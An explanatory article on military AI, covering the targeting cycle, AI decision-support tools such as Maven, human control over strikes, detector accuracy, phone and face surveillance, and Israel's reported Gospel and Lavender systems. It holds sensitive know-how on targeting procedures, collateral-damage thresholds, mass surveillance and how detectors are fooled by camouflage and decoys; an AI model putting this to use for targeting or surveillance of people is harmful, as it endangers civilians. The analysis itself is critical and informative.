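# Military AI in surveillance, targeting support and cyber operations, and human control over lethal decisions

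## How armed forces decide to strike, and where AI enters

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as spotting vehicles in satellite images, sorting intercepted messages, ranking possible targets, matching weapons to them, drafting plans, and attacking and defending computer networks. Most of this software gathers and combines information, or recommends actions, for people who then decide, and does not fire weapons itself. Specialists call this kind of software an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS). Commands across the US military use the best-known example, the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds.

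In most of these uses a person still gives the order to strike, and commanders stress this. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). He added that AI can reduce processes that take hours or days to seconds. The dispute over military AI is largely about how much a person decides when software has chosen what they see and how fast they see it.

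Armed forces mainly use three kinds of AI. Computer vision detects and labels objects in images and video. Developers train it on pictures in which people have marked objects such as trucks or launchers, and it then marks similar shapes in new pictures. Scoring models use facts about a person or a building, such as phone contacts or patterns of movement, to calculate how closely the case resembles known ones, so even a high score is not proof. Large language models, trained on text, can summarise reports, answer questions, draft plans and operate other software, but their answers can be wrong even when they read well.

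In the 1980s the US military fielded the Patriot air defence missile and the naval Aegis system, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. These systems followed rules that people had written. A rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang explain in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024). Their example is a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn patterns from data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how they reach a result. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used computer vision to analyse drone video and led to the Maven Smart System.

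Whatever the tools, the law of armed conflict sets three main rules for attacks:

- **Distinction:** attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** take feasible steps to verify the target and limit the harm.

### From a detection to a strike

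Armed forces find possible targets, approve strikes, carry them out and assess the results in a process they call the targeting cycle, or kill chain. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the cycle into six phases, some of which can run at the same time. This section illustrates the phases with an invented example, in which an enemy may be storing ballistic missiles in a warehouse on the edge of a town.

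The commander sets objectives before anyone looks for warehouses. In this example, the objective is to stop missile attacks on a port. The staff then works out which parts of the enemy's missile force matter most to that objective: launch vehicles, fuel, command links and stores. The doctrine warns against "simply servicing a list of targets", and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, from 2021, states that no target is important merely because it exists. Staff can more easily forget that warning when software can produce candidate targets in bulk.

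Then an analyst detects long trucks in a satellite image, beside a building that used to receive delivery vans. Identification is harder, because the image shows the trucks but not whether the building is used as suspected. The Air Force concedes that analysts often cannot observe a target's function directly and have to infer it, sometimes with a good deal of speculation. So they look for other sources, such as an intercepted call, a radar signature or an informant's report.

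If the suspicion holds up, an analyst opens an electronic target folder under a unique identification number and fills it with coordinates, images and legal notes. The warehouse then moves through a series of lists, starting as a nomination and becoming a candidate once the folder meets a minimum standard. A board validates it by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), and it joins the joint target list. If the commander attaches conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions, it goes on a restricted list instead. Vetting by intelligence agencies is optional. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would overwhelm the analysts, and the commander keeps the authority to strike even if an agency has doubts.

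Targets can be listed long before they are struck. Israel "banks" thousands of them ahead of a conflict in databases that use AI to track and update them, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a study by the London defence institute RUSI. Without such updates, a target's file may describe a building that has since changed owners.

The next step is to check the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies and other protected places. The law protects many of them, but others may be listed only as a matter of policy. Germany therefore entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), to make clear that attacking a listed site does not necessarily break the law. A listed site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but the commander must request its removal from the list before authorising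 a strike. The warehouse is not on the list, but a clinic 200 metres away is. The check would have missed the clinic if nobody had added it to the list.

The clinic affects two calculations that depend on each other. In weaponeering, specialists work out which weapon to use, and how many, to do the intended damage. They use a model that estimates the likely effect from the building's size and hardness, the altitude of release and the angle of fall. Each weapon then needs its own collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to people and property nearby. A Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) syllabus for the estimators' training course lists a casualty worksheet, tables of effects radii and dedicated software. If the effects of one large bomb would reach the clinic but those of two small ones would not, the staff can pick the small ones, wait for an hour when the clinic is empty, or abandon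 the target. Under the 2018 doctrine, nobody may make the decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and if the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

A military lawyer advises on whether the strike would comply with the law, and the commander then decides. By this stage the warehouse is one of many targets on a list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that US air planning routinely handles hundreds of targets per cycle, and that the commander approves, amends or rejects a prioritised list after a summary briefing. So even without AI, the commander may know a given target only from other people's summaries.

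A squadron receives the orders and plans the flight. Before the strike, the force must confirm that the target is at the location recorded in its folder and that hitting it would still serve the objective. If the force finds that the target is no longer lawful, it must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, analysts study new images to judge what the bombs destroyed, who else they harmed, and whether to strike again.

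### Planned targets and sudden ones

The warehouse does not move and the staff has time, so the force plans the strike in advance, which is called deliberate targeting. The deliberate cycle for US aircraft takes 72 hours, a timeline that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace to the Vietnam War. Planners need that time to match each target with weapons, aircraft, crews, tankers and escorts.

Suppose that on the second day a truck carrying a missile drives out of the warehouse. The plan does not cover it, and it may fire within an hour. Dynamic targeting is the procedure for targets like this, which appear too late for the deliberate cycle. The staff follows a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), in which "fix" means establishing the target's location and confirming its identity. The legal requirements stay the same, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that people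 may know less about such a target when they strike it, and that one aircraft carrying both cameras and weapons may carry out nearly all the steps with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Only a few aircraft stand by for these targets, which limits how many a force can strike.

Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in timing, whatever the target is. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. For example, a staff can plan a strike on a mobile launcher days ahead and then wait for the launcher to appear.

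### Where AI can enter

Part of the appeal of AI is a shortage of people. NATO has a limited pool of targeteers, who need formal training and accreditation, and its current systems cannot manage data at the pace required, according to JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a military centre that studies air power for the alliance. In the warehouse case, software could contribute at each step:

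| Step | What AI could supply | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A flag on the trucks in a satellite image | Whether to look closer |
| Identification | Links to intercepts and social media posts; a score for resemblance to known missile sites | Whether the evidence shows missiles |
| Target database | Updates to the entry; a draft summary | Whether the entry is current and complete |
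| No-strike check | A map of protected sites and infrastructure nearby | Whether the list has gaps |
| Civilian harm | An estimate for each strike option | Whether the harm would be excessive |
| Choice of weapon | Ranked pairings of aircraft and munitions | Which risks to accept |
| Legal review | A search of rules and past guidance | Whether the strike is lawful |
| Approval | A ranked queue of targets; an order ready to send | Whether to strike at all |
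| Strike | Tracking; an alert if the target moves | Whether to call it off |
| Assessment | A comparison of images before and after; a draft report | What happened, and to whom |

Some of these uses are more mature than others. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, published in 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds current or near-term uses in developing targets, carrying out missions and assessing strikes. Help with setting the commander's overall goals is probably still mostly an aspiration. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see high value in using software to manage target data, schedule aircraft and write orders, but they hold that it cannot replace the judgement that goes into planning a mission. They also describe flaws in the manual process that software would replace. US staffs have built their target lists in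 spreadsheets and slides that fall out of sync between headquarters, and mixing up versions can kill civilians or friendly troops.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how AI tools might work together in planning a strike. Analysts ask a system for targets and get a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. One analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The new option involves a weapon with a larger blast, so the system revises its harm estimate. The software has done all the preparation quickly, and perhaps well, but the commander and the lawyer have little time for the hardest judgement, which is how to weigh the target's escape against the added danger to civilians.

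The Joint Chiefs' 2018 doctrine encouraged commanders to automate targeting steps where possible. It also warned that users who get weather data directly from a machine might not know the data's weaknesses or whether a forecaster had reviewed it, and so might make a risky decision based on expired information. Users can likewise act on a target folder without knowing whether its information is still current or whether anyone has reviewed it.

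### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control by where a person stands in relation to the system's "loop" of sensing and acting.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. The Maven Smart System, for example, can send target details and firing orders directly to artillery units, but only after a human approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. A Patriot battery in "auto-fire" mode, for example, engages the target it has selected while the crew watches. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. A landmine is the clearest example, since it explodes under whoever steps on it.

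An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. The term covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, and some classifications include landmines. SIPRI distinguishes such weapons from AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) in several ways. An autonomous weapon operates only while the mission is under way, while an AI-DSS can shape every phase before and after it. The weapon carries out a decision that people made earlier in general terms, such as to hit any radar of a certain type within a certain area, whereas an AI-DSS informs a decision about a particular target. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a launcher will therefore attack the bus, but if an AI-DSS makes the same mistake, the bus is hit only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The user of an autonomous weapon has to foresee how it will behave after launch, while the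 user of an AI-DSS has to notice when its output is wrong.

In practice, the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is blurred. The Patriot air-defence system has both an automatic mode and a manual mode in which the operator decides whether to fire, so its classification depends on a setting. Some experimental programmes connect an AI decision-support system to fire control, so that the software aims the weapon and the human only has to confirm.

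The other reason is that the software directs the analyst's attention. Suppose an analyst receives a ranked list of forty suspected missile stores, with the warehouse third, and approves the top five after looking at each. No strike goes ahead without her approval, so she is in the loop by any definition. But she has not seen the buildings the software left off the list or the evidence it filtered out as irrelevant, and if it has missed the clinic, she very likely will too. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it. If she has too little time to check, or has come to trust the ranking, her approval may become a formality. SIPRI calls a system in that position a de facto autonomous weapon.

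Commanders have always relied on information that others filtered for them. AI software also filters information, which spares people material they could never read and may free them to think harder about the cases that matter. But a general can ask the officer who wrote a briefing why a building is on the target list and what she left out. He may be unable to get a comparable explanation from a learned model, and a force that adopts the model for speed may leave no time to question its output.

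"In the loop" is an incomplete description of human control because it indicates that a person approved a strike, but not what they knew, how long they had to decide or whether they could refuse. Those who want a stronger standard call for "meaningful human control", which requires that the person have enough information, time and authority for the decision to be truly their own. They have not agreed on how much is enough.

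## Surveillance: finding objects and people in sensor data

The information available to a person approving a strike depends first on what the sensors recorded, and then on what somebody picked out of it. People cannot review all the recordings. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the chief technology officer of the American satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, nobody reviewed the footage from some US drones that filmed around the clock. Software that searches this material makes mistakes, but without it much of the material would go unreviewed.

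### How an image becomes a detection

A detector learns from images in which people have boxed and named the objects. Thousands of people did this work in the early days of Project Maven, Nadibaidze and colleagues report. The training set also needs negative examples, such as fuel tankers and mobile cranes that look like launchers from above. Without them, a model may label any long vehicle a launcher. Pierson writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. She was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government and builds Maven's computer-vision models. The agency has planned a labelling effort worth more than $700 million, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

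In training, the model produces boxes and labels for an image, and a formula measures how far they are from the ones people made. The training program changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole set of training images many times. Developers test the result on images they held back, because a model can do well on its training images and badly on new ones.

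For each suspected object in a new image, the finished model outputs a box, a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. For the trucks beside the warehouse, it might output "missile transporter, 0.82". The software displays only the boxes that score above a threshold and uses the camera's position and angle to turn each box into map coordinates.

Users can easily misread the score. Ideally, nine in ten detections that score 0.9 would be correct, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. Air Force Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90%. The general who disclosed this said the model had been trained on the wrong data. Pierson adds that US intelligence agencies have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores.

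What a model can identify also depends on the type of sensor. In a satellite photograph where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a six-metre truck is 20 pixels long, which is enough to recognise it as a truck but often not enough to tell which kind. Radar satellites send out microwaves and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. But a truck in a radar image is a cluster of bright points, so a model trained on photographs is of little use, and developers need separate labelled radar images. One NGA library for training models holds 1.4 million licensed images, some from the radar satellite companies Capella, ICEYE and Umbra, according to NGA (2025).

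In video, a system also has to follow an object from one frame to the next. Maven's first detectors, which the US sent to Somalia, assessed each frame as a separate still. They could find an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off, and operators soon stopped using the detectors. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described this in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). The team also had to decide how to mark a person on the screen. A solid blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder, while an outline left it visible.

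Tracking software reduces the flicker. It predicts where a vehicle should be in the next frame, matches the new box to the old one by position and appearance, and can continue the track when the vehicle is briefly hidden, for example under a bridge. But if two similar trucks pass each other under trees, the software may swap their tracks, and the operator then follows the wrong truck even though the box stays steady. Manson told Hendrix that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt its tracking of a ship.

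Software can also compare new images of a place with a baseline and flag changes, such as new construction or newly arrived vehicles. Pierson describes how China does this in the South China Sea, combining satellite images, ships' transponder signals and coastal sensors to track vessels continuously and flag unusual loitering or changes of formation. Her account relies on open-source reporting and commercial imagery, so it is better evidence of the systems' purpose than of their accuracy. She argues that continuous tracking and early warning benefit China even if the software misclassifies some ships.

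### Precision, recall and the threshold

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose an area contains 100 military vehicles and the software displays 90 detections, of which 60 are correct. Precision is 60 out of 90, or 67%, and the other 30 detections are false alarms. Recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%, because the software misses 40 vehicles.

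Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. In this invented case, the same model on the same images might give:

| Threshold | Detections shown | Correct | False alarms | Vehicles missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 55 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 67% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 85 | 115 | 15 | 43% | 85% |

The best setting depends on the job. A staff that fears a missile launch may accept 115 false alarms to miss only 15 vehicles, if it has people to check 200 boxes. A staff choosing what to bomb needs high precision. When software counts people near a target, low recall is the greater danger, because each person it misses makes the strike look safer than it is.

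Checking the detector's boxes can improve precision but not recall. An analyst who correctly rejects all 30 false alarms among the 90 boxes raises precision to 100%, but recall stays at 60% because the other 40 vehicles have no box to check. Someone would have to search the images without the software to find them. Pierson wants machine detection to be the default and manual scanning to be an exception that staff must justify. That would free analysts for harder work, but it would also remove most of the searches that could reveal what the detector misses, unless the agency kept some as a regular audit.

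### What the published figures show

Bloomberg published the best-known measurements of Maven in February 2024. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues' summary, human analysts at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% on a cloudy or snowy day. Air Force Times repeats the figures but refers to "objects" instead of tanks and puts Maven's accuracy in bad conditions below 30%.

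These numbers are hard to interpret because neither account gives the number of images, the threshold, or whether "correct" refers to precision or recall. A recall of 60% would mean the software missed four in ten tanks, while a precision of 60% would mean four in ten of its detections were wrong. The comparison with analysts also leaves out time. A detector that finds only 60% of tanks can still find some in footage that nobody would otherwise have watched.

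The figures are also out of date, and Maven's models had already changed a good deal by then. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, although on one raid the software found a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the developers had trained those first models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, so local data alone did not make them reliable. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that US staff gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight, using the long column of Russian armour on the road to Kyiv.

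Official statements since then have been more favourable and less exact. NGA lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among Maven's achievements, but gives no figures. As the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth made much the same claim in May 2024, three months after the Bloomberg report. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), he said that the agency was handling millions of detections a day and that the models' time lag had improved by 80% in a year. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now see them within minutes with detections already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

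All of that concerns speed and volume. The models are very probably better than those of early 2024, but a claim that they match human performance means little without the task, the conditions and the threshold. NGA now runs an accreditation scheme meant to set standards for such models. Whitworth announced the first two accredited models in May 2025, and in 2026 the agency ran a wider campaign for computer-vision models, open until 21 July, as SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports.

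Pierson notes that for general analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank, but for targeting it may matter whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two similar Soviet-designed tanks. A model could do well on the first task and poorly on the second with the same images. This qualifies her claim that the technology is mature and that only institutions hold it back. Her evidence supports that claim for change detection and for directing analysts' attention, but she concedes that the labels needed for identification precise enough to strike on are hard to obtain and soon go out of date.

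### Why detectors fail

Camouflage lowers recall because netting, foliage or a shed roof hides the outline and texture that the model relies on. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones for the front, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His figure is a practitioner's estimate, not a test result. He expects the technology to work well in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open, and he wants drones to rely less and less on their operators. For now, his company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to the outlet leave the final decision to strike to a person. Matviyuk gave the risk to civilians as his reason.

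Decoys lower a detector's precision because it responds to how an object looks, so it classifies a good wooden copy of a launcher as a launcher. People fall for copies too. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukrainian replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The usual defence is a second kind of sensor, since a wooden launcher gives off no engine heat and sends no radio traffic. An NGA official told Defense One (2025) that analysts always look for corroboration before they treat an identification as positive. Corroboration helps only if the second source is independent, because two models trained on the same labels may both mistake the same decoy for a real launcher.

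Changes in weather, terrain or viewing angle can also make a model less reliable. A model learns whatever distinguished trucks from background in its training images, which may include the colour of sand or the length of a shadow, and some of those cues disappear when it snows. Developers can add snowy images, as they did in 2022, but an enemy also adapts deliberately, with new paint, new screens and modified vehicles. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete, and that secrecy rules often keep developers from getting the new images they need. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that test data from one conflict may be a poor guide to how a system will behave in another.

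### Calls, messages and phone locations

An overhead camera can show that someone is standing by a truck, but rarely who it is. Armed forces rely more on phone data, messages and facial recognition to identify and follow individuals.

Intercepted communications include content, which is what people say or write, and metadata, which records which number contacted which, when, for how long and near which mast. Content needs more processing. Software turns speech into text, may translate it, and indexes it so that an officer can search by word, number or speaker. Errors carry forward, so a name transcribed incorrectly is also wrong in the translation and leads to wrong search results.

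The best-documented recent case of bulk interception in war involves Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that since 2022 the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' mobile phone calls, from both Gaza and the West Bank, on Microsoft's cloud. They based this on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and from Israeli intelligence. According to the documents, servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. That equals roughly 200 million hours of audio, which would take one person 100,000 years to hear at 2,000 hours a year. Some of the data may have belonged to other units.

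An archive on that scale lets officers go back through the calls of people who were not suspects when the calls were made, whereas a traditional wiretap begins with a suspect. Intelligence sources told the reporters that before strikes on individuals in crowded areas, officers had examined the calls of people nearby. The documents covered storage and contracts, and the sources described how officers generally used the archive, but neither lets an outsider trace a particular strike to a particular recording. Microsoft withdrew some services from the unit the following month.

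Language models appeal to intelligence services because the services intercept more conversations than anyone can listen to. In March 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 had been building a large language model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations, so that officers could ask it about people under surveillance. Their sources said that training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had started using the model. A search engine returns the original recording, but a language model can write a summary that drops a "not" or reports a joke as a plan. The officer will notice such an error only by going back to the recording.

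The US Project Maven was also translating and analysing captured enemy documents as well as video, Manson told Hendrix. In Ukraine, the Maven Smart System took in social media posts, and US staff used software to estimate from them whether local opinion was shifting towards Russia. Manson said they wanted to know where Ukraine could best use limited troops and munitions. She described no case in which they picked out individuals this way. According to CSIS, a former Maven technology chief at NGA told her that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections.

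Phone location data is simpler to collect and easier to overrate. A connection to a mast locates a phone to within hundreds of metres in a city and within kilometres elsewhere. An app that uses satellite positioning can locate it to within a few metres, and many apps sell that data. In 2020 the news site Motherboard found that US Special Operations Command had bought access to a commercial tool built on such data. Such purchase records show that a military could look up phones, but not who it was looking for.

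Phone-tracking data gives the location of a phone, which its owner may have lent, sold or left at home. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that Israel uses in Gaza and says they rely on "faulty data and inexact approximations". One tracks phones to monitor how many people have left an area after an evacuation order. If a family stays but cannot charge its phones because the district has no electricity, such a tool can wrongly count them as having left.

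Analysts build these traces into a pattern of life, a picture of what a person or place normally does, such as where someone sleeps, whom they call on Fridays or when lorries arrive. Software then flags behaviour that departs from the pattern or resembles a known one. The US National Security Agency's Skynet programme applied this to phone metadata from Pakistan, scoring people on their travel, contacts and calling habits to find couriers for armed groups. It flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who travelled to regions where militants were and met them for his reporting. Leaked agency slides are the main evidence for the programme. They show how it worked and that it flagged Zaidan, but not how far its output contributed to any drone strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that it was probably only one part of identifying targets.

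### Face recognition

Face recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a list of numbers that should be similar for any picture of the same person. It then measures the distance between this list and each list stored for a known face, and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. As with vehicles, a looser threshold finds more wanted people but also produces more false matches.

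The length of the watchlist matters as much as the threshold. Suppose one in 10,000 comparisons between two different people produces a false match. Checking a traveller against a single passport photograph then carries a 0.01% chance of a false match. Checking the same traveller against a watchlist of 1,000 people raises the chance of at least one false match to 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, if the comparisons are independent. If 10,000 innocent people passed through a checkpoint using that watchlist, about 950 would trigger an alert. Good software has a far lower false-match rate on clear, front-facing photographs, but faces at a wartime checkpoint may be dusty, injured, turned away or badly lit.

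In March 2024 the New York Times, citing interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers, reported that Israel was using face recognition on Palestinians in Gaza. The military first used it to look for hostages and then, as the ground offensive continued, for people with suspected ties to Hamas. It set up cameras at checkpoints along the roads that displaced people took south. The programme combined technology from the Israeli company Corsight with Google Photos. Officers said it struggled with grainy footage and partly hidden faces, and had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. The poet Mosab Abu Toha was picked out at one checkpoint in November 2023. Soldiers detained him for two days, and he said they beat him. The article gives no error rate for the system and no count of how many people soldiers detained because of it.

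Ukraine began using face recognition software from the American company Clearview AI for free in March 2022. The company's chief executive told Reuters that its database included more than two billion images from the Russian social network VKontakte. Ukrainian officials used the software to identify dead Russian soldiers and inform their families, so a false match could lead them to notify the wrong family.

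Less is known about Russia's use of such tools in the war. Ukrainians who passed through Russian "filtration", the screening of civilians from occupied areas, have described officers photographing their faces, taking fingerprints and searching their phones, but they could not see whether or how software later processed this data. The evidence from inside Russia is firmer: in 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that face recognition had played an important part in the arrest of hundreds of protesters.

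The best evidence about China's surveillance of people concerns the police. Official documents from Xinjiang, leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and published in 2019, describe a platform that combines data from sources such as checkpoints, cameras and phones and sends the police lists of people to investigate. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for internment. The documents do not show whether the Chinese army has a similar system for use in war.

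## Scoring people and buildings as targets

A military that holds data on a whole population's calls, locations and faces can also use software to search it for people and buildings to attack. The best-documented case is Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on October 7, 2023. +972 Magazine and Local Call have described three Israeli systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to attack, Lavender scores people as potential targets, and Where's Daddy? alerts officers when a targeted person comes home. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined all three, among other digital tools. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and the army disputes much of it.

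### How a score becomes a list

Developers start with known cases, usually people whom intelligence officers already consider fighters and people whom they do not. For each person, the developers record facts, called features, such as how many known fighters the person phones or how often they change address. During training, the software gives more weight to the features that best separate the two groups. It then calculates a score for everyone whose data it holds, including people no officer has looked at. Officers rank these people by score and choose a cut-off, and everyone above it goes on the list.

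*The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", does not mention Lavender but describes a similar "target machine". *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) identified Y.S. as the commander of Unit 8200. The book suggests features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone every few months and moving house often. All of these can have innocent explanations, and some are common in war, when displaced families move repeatedly and people lose their phones. Y.S. wrote that people choose the features at first and the machine later finds others itself. He wanted to remove a human "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, though he also wrote that people would still decide whether to attack.

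### The base-rate problem

Fighters make up a small share of most populations, so even with a low error rate, most of the people on a list can be civilians. Suppose an area has 10,000 fighters and 990,000 civilians. The software correctly flags 90% of the fighters, or 9,000 people, and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians, or 19,800 people. Only 9,000 of the 28,800 people listed are fighters, a precision of 31%. The software has still classified about 98% of the population correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy.

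As with the vehicle detector, a lower cut-off brings in more names and usually reduces precision. With invented error rates for two other settings, the same population might give:

| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Names on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 990 | 6,990 | 86% |
| Middle | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 | 31% |
| Low | 9,700 | 59,400 | 69,100 | 14% |

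Each lower cut-off adds people who are less likely to be fighters than the average person on the whole list. Lowering the cut-off from high to middle adds 21,810 people, of whom 3,000, or about one in seven, are fighters. Lowering it from middle to low adds another 40,300, of whom 700, or fewer than one in fifty, are fighters. The people who most resemble known fighters are already on the short list, so an officer who checked that list and found it 86% correct would have learned little about the people added later.

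Scoring works much better on a group that other evidence has already narrowed down. If 500 of 1,000 people seen at a rocket site are fighters, software with the middle setting's error rates would flag 450 people who are fighters and 10 who are not, a precision of 98%.

### Gospel and the supply of buildings

*'A mass assassination factory'*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, cites intelligence sources who said that Israel's air force ran out of targets after three weeks of strikes in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. The army had set up a targets division in 2019, with hundreds of soldiers and AI software. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the "machine" generated 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. He gave no figure for how many of the new targets were sound.

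In the war that began in October 2023, the Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. In 2014 it struck at most 6,231 in 51 days, or about 120 a day. The army confirmed on November 2, 2023 that it was using Gospel to "produce targets at a fast pace". It has not published how many of the 15,000 targets came from the software, so the two totals alone don't show Gospel's effect.

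According to the magazine's sources, Gospel's recommendations included the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Each home's target file contained an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. A general directive called "Collateral Damage 5" would authorise strikes on every home with an estimate of five or fewer, so commanders could approve a whole batch of strikes by raising that number. A member of the targets division said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. These accounts do not include an error rate for Gospel or any description of the examples it learned from.

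Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the government wanted more destruction than the army's procedures could supply, and that AI made it possible. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, in which the chief of staff said that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don’t care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. If the account is accurate, it shows strong political pressure for more strikes. But it also weakens Ben Daniel's claim that bombing on this scale required AI, since a government that did not care about targets might have ordered heavy bombing anyway.

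### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

A change of policy created the need for Lavender. In earlier wars, the Israeli army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers first had to gather and cross-check evidence about each one. After October 7, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes, whatever their rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

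Six intelligence officers told Abraham that the system gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Four of them said it had marked some 37,000 people. One, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., described 37,000 as the peak and said the number depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". He said that when officers ran short of people with high enough ratings, they attacked people with lower ones because superiors were shouting for more targets.

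The definition of "operative" mattered as much as the cut-off. Hamas governed Gaza, so police officers and rescue workers were on its payroll without necessarily being fighters. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained this way treats a rescue worker's calling habits as signs of an operative. If testers use the same labels, they will count the rescue workers it flags as correct identifications, so the error rate will not include these mistakes.

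Other cases are harder to label. One source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without pay, or who used to belong and has left, is an operative. Better data would not settle this, because somebody has to decide which kinds of connection make a person an operative, and that decision affected whom the army might kill.

### What the 90% figure measured

The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The widely quoted 10% error rate comes from this sample. After the check, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence.

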